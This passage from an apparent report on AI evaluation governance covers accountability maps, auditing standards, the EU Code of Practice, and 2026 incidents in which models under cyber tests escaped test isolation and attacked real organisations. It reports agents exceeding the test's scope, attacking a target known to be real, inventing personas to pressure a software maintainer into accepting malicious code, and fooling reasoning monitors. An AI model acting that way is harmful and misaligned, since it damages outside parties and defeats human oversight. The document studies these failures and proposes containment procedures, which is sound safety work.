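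*Engineering a Safer World* lists poor coordination among controllers as one of the general causes of accidents. It can occur even when every cell has a capable owner. Suppose that Heron starts copying files from a customer's computers without permission. Novak suspends the account, which Novak has the authority to do. Farah has isolated Heron and wants to keep it running for another hour to learn where the files were going. Both decisions are sensible, but the suspension stops Heron and Farah loses the evidence. A RACI chart wouldn't reveal the conflict, because each task has one accountable person. Novak and Farah need to agree beforehand whose decision takes precedence in an incident.

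Controllers also depend on information from the people above them. The fighter pilots who shot down the two American helicopters over Iraq had a list of aircraft types that couldn't receive their usual jam-resistant radio broadcasts, and they were to use an ordinary mode for those types. The helicopters also lacked the newer equipment, but their type wasn't on the list, so the pilots used the jam-resistant mode and the crews couldn't hear them. An out-of-date list of model versions could mislead Reyes in much the same way.

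Leveson's analysis takes more time and expertise than a table, and someone still has to choose an owner. It is most worthwhile where two or more people can change the same running system. In the Heron map, it is therefore more useful for monitoring and response than for the decision column.

### How financial auditors split their work

A large company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries, so auditors often have to combine the work of several firms. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), which covers audits of company groups, makes one person, the *group engagement partner* at the lead firm, responsible for the whole audit. The subsidiaries' auditors count as members of the partner's team. The partner can assign work to them but must be involved enough to judge whether their conclusions are sound. An error can survive if a subsidiary's auditor misses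 it and the lead firm then fails to notice.

If the company's management restricts access to people or records in a way that would make it impossible to form an opinion, the partner must refuse the job or withdraw from it. Where the law doesn't allow that, the partner does as much of the audit as possible and formally declines to give an opinion.

Putting one person in charge could make others feel less responsible for their own part of the work. In its comments on a draft of the revised standard, the accounting firm PwC said the older approach provided an extra layer of responsibility, because a partner at each subsidiary's auditor had to manage the quality of the work there.

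The United States also lets auditors divide responsibility openly. Under *AS 1206*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, a lead auditor may rely on another firm's audit of a subsidiary if its report says so. The report must name the other firm and state how much of the company that firm audited, for instance as a percentage of assets. In the regulator's sample wording, the lead auditor's opinion on the subsidiary is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". The lead auditor must still make sure that someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts are combined with the rest.

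The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and that it followed the regulator's standards. If the lead auditor doubts any of this, it must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw. Auditors don't often divide responsibility this way, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Audit Standards* (2022).

More commonly, the lead auditor supervises the other firms. In that case, it must tell them in writing about the risks it has identified in their part of the company, as RSM's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors* notes. These rules are part of a reform that applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. One aim of the reform is to involve the lead auditor more closely, according to guidance for auditors from CAQ (2024).

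In reports on service organisations, such as payroll processors and data centres, the auditor may include a subcontractor's safeguards in the examination or carve them out. If they are carved out, readers learn that the subcontractor exists and that the auditor didn't test its safeguards. The report also lists safeguards that customers must operate themselves. For a payroll processor, these might include promptly cancelling the logins of staff who leave.

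### Which of these rules suit AI evaluation?

A developer can easily copy the rule that one person answers for the whole, and Chen already has that role for Heron. But Chen works for the company, whereas a group engagement partner works for an outside firm and can refuse to give an opinion. A lead assessor from outside the developer would be a closer match. An evaluator can also decline a job, but it can report that the developer withheld access only if its contract allows it to publish, so SecureBio would be in a weaker position than an auditor in that respect.

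AI findings are also harder to combine. A group auditor can set a lower limit for errors in each subsidiary, so that many small undetected errors don't add up to a large one. This works because the errors are all sums of money, whereas a jailbreak and a score on a biology test have no common unit. Dangers can also reinforce each other. A model that is fairly good at breaking into networks and fairly good at evading monitors could be much more dangerous than either result suggests. Someone has to assess such combinations, because separate laboratory reports won't cover them.

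Openly dividing responsibility would take little work. Heron's developer could publish a sentence saying that it didn't test for network break-ins itself, that a named laboratory tested a particular version for a stated number of hours, and that its own conclusion rests solely on the laboratory's report. Readers would know whom to ask. A lead auditor can rely on another firm partly because both follow the same professional standards and answer to a regulator, but AI evaluators have no equally settled standards, so Osei would need to examine the laboratory's methods before relying on its report.

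The list of safeguards left to the customer probably transfers best. Heron's testers may have assumed that customers won't give the agent administrator passwords, or that Novak's team will read certain logs. If the testers write these assumptions down, each one can have a named owner at the developer or the customer. Publishing the list isn't enough, because a customer who never reads it will leave the safeguards switched off. Before launch, Reyes could make sure that customers have accepted responsibility for their safeguards.

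### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Developers who sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which comes from the European Commission's office for AI, promise to define who is responsible for *systemic risks*. These are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Code divides the work as follows:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
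- **Ownership:** executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks that come from them, including the response to serious incidents. They assign parts of this to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit advises the board on whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

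A developer that does all of this is presumed to comply, and smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The result is very similar to the three lines of defence. It covers the levels of a company thoroughly but doesn't require an owner at each stage of a release, or deputies. A developer could probably satisfy it and still have Heron's empty cell. The Code requires that people with these duties get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which would help some owners who can't act. But that list doesn't include the right to stop a test or a launch, which Reyes lacked.

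artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Developers describe their arrangements in safety frameworks, and the Code has influenced what people expect these to look like. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the Code, and its section on risk responsibility covers defined duties, resources and risk culture. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence of what any company does. Readers of a developer's 2026 framework could check whether it assigns each risk to a post held by one person or only to a committee, and whether that person can delay a release without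 the consent of the executive who wants to launch.

### Can a map be more than paperwork?

The map may go unused, and there is evidence from other fields to support this concern. The nurses' required double checks in Sydney had largely become a formality. Auditors have detailed rules and a regulator, yet the SEC statement *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* describes continuing failures by lead auditors to plan, supervise and evaluate other firms' work. In some cases the lead auditor had relied on an affiliated firm that played a substantial role in the audit but wasn't registered with the audit regulator.

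A map could also do harm if people see it as a list of whom to punish. Hodges (2020), in *Science-Based Regulation in Financial Services*, argues that many accountability rules don't make clear whether they aim to blame people or help them do the right thing. He concludes that blame and deterrence will have limited success in preventing major disasters, and that an open and just culture may work better under the right conditions. His evidence concerns finance, but the same worry applies here, because an owner who expects punishment has a reason to define the job narrowly and keep quiet about a bad result. The EU Code covers part of this problem. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

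A developer can check with little effort whether people use its map. It can ask owners, without the table in front of them, what they may decide and who their deputy is. It can send an invented finding to one of the testers and follow where it goes, or telephone Kim on a Sunday. Wrong answers show which cells to correct before a real finding arrives.

The map also needs an owner, who updates it when the model, the laboratory or the staff change. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4 but used the same navigation software, and it was lost soon after launch. If, a week before release, Heron gains the ability to make payments, the four risks in the table may no longer be the right ones.

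## Securing tests that an outside evaluator runs

In the Heron example, Osei can withhold the model until the outside laboratory proves that its test machines are ready. Anthropic had no settled procedure for getting such proof from Irregular, which builds some of Anthropic's cyber tests and helps run them. In the first half of 2026, Claude models reached the internet from test machines that Anthropic believed had no outside connection, and broke into the systems of real organisations.

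### A misunderstanding about internet access

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability. The network boundary was therefore the main protection for everyone outside. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models did have internet access because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and neither company knew.

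Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. His company hadn't set up the isolation guards as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. That explains the wrong setting, but not why it lasted through months of testing. Anthropic wrote the statement about the network, while Irregular controlled the network. Apparently neither company had assigned anyone to check the statement against the network.

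It took an unrelated accident at another company to bring the problem to light:

- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face.
- On Thursday 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests, found signs of internet access and stopped them all the same day.
- On 24 July it identified three incidents.
- On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.
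- On 30 July it published its account.

Anthropic stopped its own tests quickly, but Irregular didn't hear about the problem until after the weekend. For three days, Irregular could have kept testing other clients' models on machines that Anthropic had reason to distrust.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems. In four of the six, the model attacked the same organisation, whose website happened to share a name with the invented target. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the remaining run, a model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. The earliest incident happened in April.

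This count turned out to be too low. While collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, according to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic and Irregular had each kept a list of every run on Irregular's machines, comparing the lists might have exposed the missing set in July.

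### What either side could have checked

Anthropic acknowledges several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Others follow from Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* and from what happened in the runs.

| Check | Who could have made it | How it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Try to open a public website from the test machines | Either company | Reveals the open connection before any model runs |
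| Go through a written description of the set-up | Both together | Reveals whether they agree about internet access |
| Look up each invented company name | Irregular | Reveals a real website with the same name |
| Confirm that the simulated target responds | Irregular | Removes one reason for a model to look elsewhere |
| State in the prompt which systems the model may attack | Anthropic | Makes it harder to mistake a real company for a target |
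| Monitor the run as it happens | Either company | Allows someone to stop an attack that has begun |
| Read more transcripts and network logs afterwards | Either company | Reveals early incidents in time to prevent later ones |

Irregular normally checked its invented names, but it missed this match because the real website wasn't widely known. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, since someone can register a matching name after the designers finish the test.

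The network check is the most valuable because it covers every run at once. Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute when incidents are so rare, in this case six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the attack on a real company among permitted attacks on imaginary ones, often hundreds of steps into the run.

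Irregular was also short of time, as it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations with varying settings. That helps explain the mistake but hardly excuses leaving out a check that takes minutes. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

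The models' behaviour also contributed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had found that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and that one had recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline.

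### One evaluator with several clients

Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the same problem led to break-ins during their tests.

| Developer | What its models did | When it learned of this | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into real systems in four incidents | 23–24 July, and August for the January incident | 30 July, and September for the January incident |
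| OpenAI | Exploited a real website with the same name as the invented target | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or exposed passwords | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Irregular warned other developers quickly once Anthropic had raised the alarm. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days later and learned that other laboratories had had related incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the developers concerned in late July. But Google's models had broken into the three companies in May, and Anthropic's first known incident was in January. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the January incident when it happened, a warning could have prevented the later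 break-ins.

The public had to wait longer to learn of the incidents. Meta confirmed its incident after Anthropic and OpenAI had described theirs, and Irregular then attributed Meta's to the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Google confirmed its three incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It told the companies concerned but saw no need for a public announcement, because its model had stopped in each case and done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

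The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any other clients had had the same problem. Later that month Irregular published its own account, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google, which had known for weeks, still hadn't commented. A developer deciding in August whether to hire Irregular would have known about only three of the four affected clients.

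It is also unclear how widespread the fault was. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario and maintains that the disclosures don't describe materially separate incidents. Yet Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If the fault was in one scenario, Irregular could fix it by withdrawing that scenario, but if it was in how Irregular set up its machines, every client needs to check every test that it ran on them. Anthropic's account suggests that the fault was in the setup.

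Either way, this was a common-cause failure. The four developers had their own security teams, but all relied on Irregular to keep the models offline, so having more developers involved didn't mean more people checked the connection. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (August 2026) called this a single point of failure.

Using more evaluators would only partly solve the problem. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, or in an incident during a test of the Kimi model by another firm, Frontier Security. Frontier Security was using benchmark software from AISI, so even separate evaluators may depend on the same tools. A shared evaluator can also warn all its clients at once. If the four developers had each used a different firm, and all four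 firms had made the same mistake, three of the developers might have learned of Anthropic's discovery only when it became public.

An evaluator can only warn the right clients if it knows which of them used the faulty set-up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that each evaluation should leave a "receipt", so that a client can find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its runs. The contract could also require the evaluator to warn every affected client within one working day. The warning only needs to identify the setting, the dates and the runs to examine, without naming the client that found the fault or describing its model. Transcripts are more sensitive, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance how to share them.

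### When internet access is deliberate

The incident at AISI in July 2026 had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its machines to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do without them. Someone who tested the connection beforehand would have found it working as intended.

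AISI ran one challenge 122 times, using seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted outside the scope of the test on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being careful.

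AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, partly because the team running the test was in the same organisation as the security team and could start reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for this test. The one-hour containment time is therefore good evidence about AISI's response, but not about how quickly it could detect an agent leaving the test's scope.

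AISI had also made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent went out of scope even though it had the right instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

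AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Someone needs to be responsible for rechecking this kind of assumption too. In the Heron map, that could be Osei, who would reconsider for each new model whether it is still safe to combine internet access with disabled classifiers.

One developer's test can also affect another's when they share an evaluator. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Neither developer could have prevented this alone, and a model that uses what another left behind takes a slightly different test. An evaluator can reduce this risk by cleaning up after each run and checking whether agents have left anything online.

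### A procedure for the next test

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

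The practices cover what to do but mostly don't specify who confirms it was done or what records to keep. Here is one way to fill those gaps for the Heron test. Marsh, another invented person, leads the work at the outside laboratory, and Osei remains the risk owner at the developer. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment.

| Step | Who does it | Who confirms it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
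| 1. Isolate the sandbox, leaving only the connection to the model | Marsh's engineers | Osei's engineer tries to reach the internet before every evaluation | Network settings and dated results |
| 2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox | Marsh's engineers, under close supervision | Osei's security staff review the results | Transcript, weaknesses and repairs |
| 3. Make sure that each task has a solution within the scope | The task's author | A colleague at the laboratory solves it | The solution and the version of the task |
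| 4. Write the scope into the prompt as instructions | Marsh | Osei compares it with the agreed set-up | The exact prompt and both approvals |
| 5. Monitor every run live | Marsh's monitoring staff | Osei's engineer stages a harmless breach of scope | Logs, and the time the alert took to arrive |
| 6. End any run that leaves the scope | The monitor, which also alerts Marsh | Osei checks that the run has ended and approves any restart | Times, reason for stopping and restart decision |

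Step 1 has to happen before every evaluation because someone may have changed the settings since the last one. In step 2, the model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It does this without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. A laboratory that has only 48 hours for the whole job will struggle to do this, so the contract needs to allow enough time.

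Step 3 matters for more than fair scoring, because an agent is more likely to look for another way to reach its goal when a target is offline or a task has no solution. The person who confirms the solution should use the same version the model will get, since a last-minute change could break the task.

The wording in step 4 also matters. If an engineer leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. An instruction is only one safeguard, though, because the model may not follow it. Anthropic reports that in a simulated exercise it built later, where the only solution was outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

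For step 5, Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Reasoning alone can mislead a monitor. Some monitors that Anthropic tried, which review a model's reasoning after the event, missed the incident with the malicious package because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A record of traffic to a real website doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these behaviours, although it has so far tested them mainly on incidents it already knew about.

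Anthropic's rule ends the run that broke the scope, but hundreds of other runs may be using the same settings. Step 6 should therefore add that one unexplained connection to the internet stops them all, and Marsh and Osei should agree to this beforehand. Anthropic and AISI each had the power to stop their related tests alone, and both did so when they discovered their incidents. The contract should give Marsh and Osei that power separately, so that neither has to reach the other first.

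In October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices on similar topics. The agencies advise companies to start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before a restart, companies should also confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. At Heron's developer, the senior leader would probably be Chen, who may be keen to launch, so Osei should keep the right to delay a test even after Chen has approved it.

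### What tighter control costs

A test sealed off from the internet may underestimate what a model can do, since real attackers use the internet to look up information and download tools. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without internet access. If a model gets a low score for this reason, the developer may release it with weaker safeguards, which may put the people protected during the test in more danger afterwards. Semafor reported that Irregular nevertheless cut off internet access entirely after the incidents, until it had a new way to contain the models.

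An evaluator can give agents limited internet access instead of sealing the network or leaving it open. The US agencies recommend a short list of permitted addresses, which agents can reach only through a monitored gateway. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and from now on its staff will have to justify internet access each time. But a list of addresses may not be enough. AISI's agents made many of their attempts to do damage on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which an evaluator might well allow for downloading tools. The gateway would need to let agents download files from such a site but block them from posting or creating accounts there.

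Anthropic hasn't ruled out internet access for unreleased models. It will work with an evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop runs in which a model leaves its declared scope. That condition seems sensible, and the staged breach in step 5 would help to show whether the evaluator meets it. However, stopping runs early affects the measurement. If a monitor stops 20 of 100 runs, the evaluator should report them separately, because counting them as failures could make the model look less capable than it is.

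The rules could also make evaluators less independent, since the company whose model is being tested now sets conditions for the test and has a say in whether the model may use the internet. An evaluator has a strong reason to agree if it wants access to the next model, because the company can refuse it. According to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though it did give access to similar US organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

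Rules from a public body would give developers less control over the terms. In a letter to Meta about its incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Until such rules exist, a contract can at least separate checks on the test's safety from access to its content. Osei's engineer needs to see the network settings and try the connection, but not see the tasks or their solutions, so a colleague of the task's author confirms step 3. If the developer saw the tasks in advance, it could train the model to do well or badly on them.

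Osei's right to stop the test is harder to reconcile with independence, because a developer could use it to cut short a test that was producing embarrassing results. Taking the right away would be dangerous, so the contract should discourage its misuse. Osei would have to record the reason at the time, and the laboratory would be free to report publicly that the developer had stopped the test and what reason it gave.

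Marsh and Osei could also hire a separate security firm to confirm the isolation, which would keep the developer further from the laboratory's work. The firm wouldn't need access to the model or the tasks. But if every laboratory hired the same firm, it could become another source of common-cause failure. It would still be worth having someone at the laboratory try to open a website from the test machine before giving the model access to it.

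## What testers must be told and what their reports must say

Once Marsh has a safe test machine, the laboratory still needs a model to run on it and a lot of information about that model. Osei has most of this information, and Marsh can't always tell when something is missing. For example, Marsh can't tell from a score whether the right filters were on.

### What the laboratory needs from the developer

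| What Marsh needs | How the result can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version | The report describes a model that customers never use |
| The active safeguards | A blocked request looks like something Heron can't do |
| The tools and harness | Heron fails for lack of a tool that customers will give it |
| Known weaknesses | The team spends its time rediscovering them, and readers take them for new ones |
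| Earlier findings | Nobody checks whether an earlier repair worked |
| Enough time and computing budget | "No attack found" may only mean that the team ran out of time |
| The right level of access | The team sees what Heron did but not its reasoning |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long task so that the model kept the relevant facts. A laboratory with a plainer harness would have recorded lower scores for the same model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This makes low scores easier to interpret, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test.

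The time testers have can matter just as much. AISI's red team took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a team with only four hours might have reported finding none.

Apollo Research's test of the same model shows why the level of access matters. Apollo wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the first, reassuring finding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research that found many rigorous audits need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs.

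Evaluators may not know at the start what access they will need, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The contract should therefore let Marsh ask for more access during the test. If Osei refuses, Marsh should record the refusal and explain how it limits the result.

### When the tested model isn't the one that ships

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Early copies give outsiders more time to test, and the developer can still fix what they find. But "we tested o3" could then refer to any of several versions, so readers need to know which one produced each result.

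Tests of an early checkpoint can understate or overstate the released model's risks. If the developer then trains it further in programming, the released model may be much better at breaking into networks than the report suggests. If the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, the report may describe a jailbreak that no longer works. Even a launch candidate or its filters may change in the last few days before release. A configuration issue, like the one in AISI's retest of GPT-5.5, can also keep outsiders from checking the final version.

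A mismatch can be acceptable if the developer admits it and gives a reason, as OpenAI does when it applies GPT-5.5's results to GPT-5.5 Pro. Readers may disagree with the reason, but they know to check it.

The model is also only part of the system customers use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. This is harder on an isolated machine. If Heron normally looks things up in a customer's database, Marsh's team has to build a substitute that returns realistic answers.

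Osei can help by writing a version record that identifies the copy of the model, its filters, its harness and its standing instructions. Marsh includes the record in the report. Before launch, Reyes compares the record with the release version. If they differ, Osei lists the changes and Marsh repeats part of the test.

A short repeat will reveal only large changes, though. If two identical versions each solve about a quarter of 40 tasks on average, luck alone will make their scores differ by up to about 19 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. With 400 tasks, that figure falls to about 6 points.

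### Should testers see what others have found?

Suppose Osei already has two reports on Heron from other teams. Sharing them would save Marsh days of work, but it would also prime Marsh's team, as the nurses in Sydney were. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that people who attack safeguards may benefit from a list of known weaknesses, but it also wants outsiders to bring a fresh perspective.

Osei can avoid much of this conflict by sharing the facts about the system but withholding other people's conclusions. Marsh always needs to know the version, the safeguards, the tools and any safety warnings. If an earlier tester saw Heron attack a machine outside the scope, Marsh should know before the first run, even if this makes the new test less independent.

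In *blind testing*, the team does not see earlier conclusions. This suits a close decision, such as whether Heron has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, because the developer needs an independent second opinion. The duplicated work also helps the developer estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose that one team finds 12 flaws and another, working blind, finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it may have found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two teams together have found 16. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. If the second team had read the first team's list, the overlap would be of little use for this estimate.

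With *staged disclosure*, the team starts blind and submits a dated preliminary conclusion. It then reads the earlier findings and uses the remaining time to fill gaps and check repairs. The final report contains both conclusions, so readers can see what changed the team's mind. This is probably the best default for a release like Heron's, but a laboratory with only 48 hours might not get beyond the blind stage.

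*Full sharing* suits work that outsiders can't sensibly repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers can run such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors. It changed the experiment in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can find mistakes in an experiment, but they may not think of one that the developer never tried. Full sharing also suits retesting a repair, because the tester has to know what the flaw was.

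### What the outsiders were there to do

The gpt-oss assessors were checking OpenAI's work, a role the Frontier Model Forum calls *confirmation*. In confirmation, outsiders may rerun the developer's tests, review its methods or examine whether its conclusions follow from its results. In a *robustness* assessment, they use their own methods or attack the safeguards to see whether the developer's conclusions hold. In *supplementation*, they do part of the developer's assessment because the developer lacks the expertise or staff.

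Readers can easily confuse these functions. Suppose Heron's developer announces that "an outside laboratory assessed biological risk and found it acceptable". If the laboratory was confirming the developer's work, this could mean that it considered the developer's tests reasonable without ever running Heron. If it was assessing robustness, the statement would mean that it had reached the same conclusion by a different method. If it was supplementing the developer's work, the laboratory's assessment might be the only one, and nobody would have checked it.

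Testers also need different access for each function. To rerun a test, outsiders may need a nearly identical copy of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. To run their own tests, they may need only a representative version of the model. Reviewers who work only from documents learn how the developer designed a safeguard, but they can't see how it performs under attack. A report should therefore name its function at the start. Otherwise Chen might count two reviews of the same in-house test as two separate tests.

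### Who controls the report?

A developer could still edit or suppress an unwelcome report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has tried to set minimum conditions for independent work. It published them on 4 December 2025 as AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its own commitments under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to choose and interpret tests, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

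SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove results for being unfavourable. It also tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions, which is useful because readers can't judge the importance of text they can't see.

OpenAI's contracts have given it more control over what testers publish. The excerpts it published in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't stop it from withholding approval for other reasons. One excerpt also treats the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester might need permission even to tell readers about the restriction.

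The tested version can also affect what testers may publish. Under one excerpt, researchers may publish non-commercial results from a publicly released version without OpenAI's approval, but not results from unreleased versions. A tester who had only an early checkpoint could therefore still need approval long after launch. The restriction generally lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets.

In practice, developers may allow more than their contracts require. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published work on OpenAI's models after a review, and SecureBio released its own report on GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's principles are hard to reconcile with the press report that it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, unless the contract limits Anthropic's reasons for refusing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls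 for evaluators to have full editorial control, to be open about the terms of their work, and to be free to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

Critics doubt that AEF-1 guarantees independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that it can't stop developers from using future access to influence an evaluation. This second problem is harder to fix, because a longer disclosure form could cover job offers but wouldn't stop an evaluator from wanting the next invitation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes a lopsided relationship between companies and evaluators, with no uniform rules to correct it.

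### Writing for someone who wasn't there

An uncensored report can still be useless to the person who has to act on it. Suppose that Marsh's team notices a problem during the network test and writes:

> Heron can sometimes be persuaded to exceed its permissions. We recommend further work on robustness.

Osei, who commissioned the test, can't tell from this how serious the problem is or who should deal with it. In fact it belongs to Ito, who owns the risk that Heron goes beyond its user's limits. Here is the same finding in a form that Osei could forward without explanation (the details are invented):

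| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron sometimes deletes files outside the folder its user has chosen, if a document it is reading tells it to. |
| Conditions | Snapshot 14 with release filters and file tools on; no internet access; at most 200 steps per run; 9–12 March. |
| Evidence | Heron did this in 11 of 80 runs, and in none of 80 matching runs without the planted instruction. Two people read every transcript. |
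| Confidence | High that the problem is real. The rate on similar tasks is probably between 8% and 23%. |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, customers' own tools, and longer runs. |
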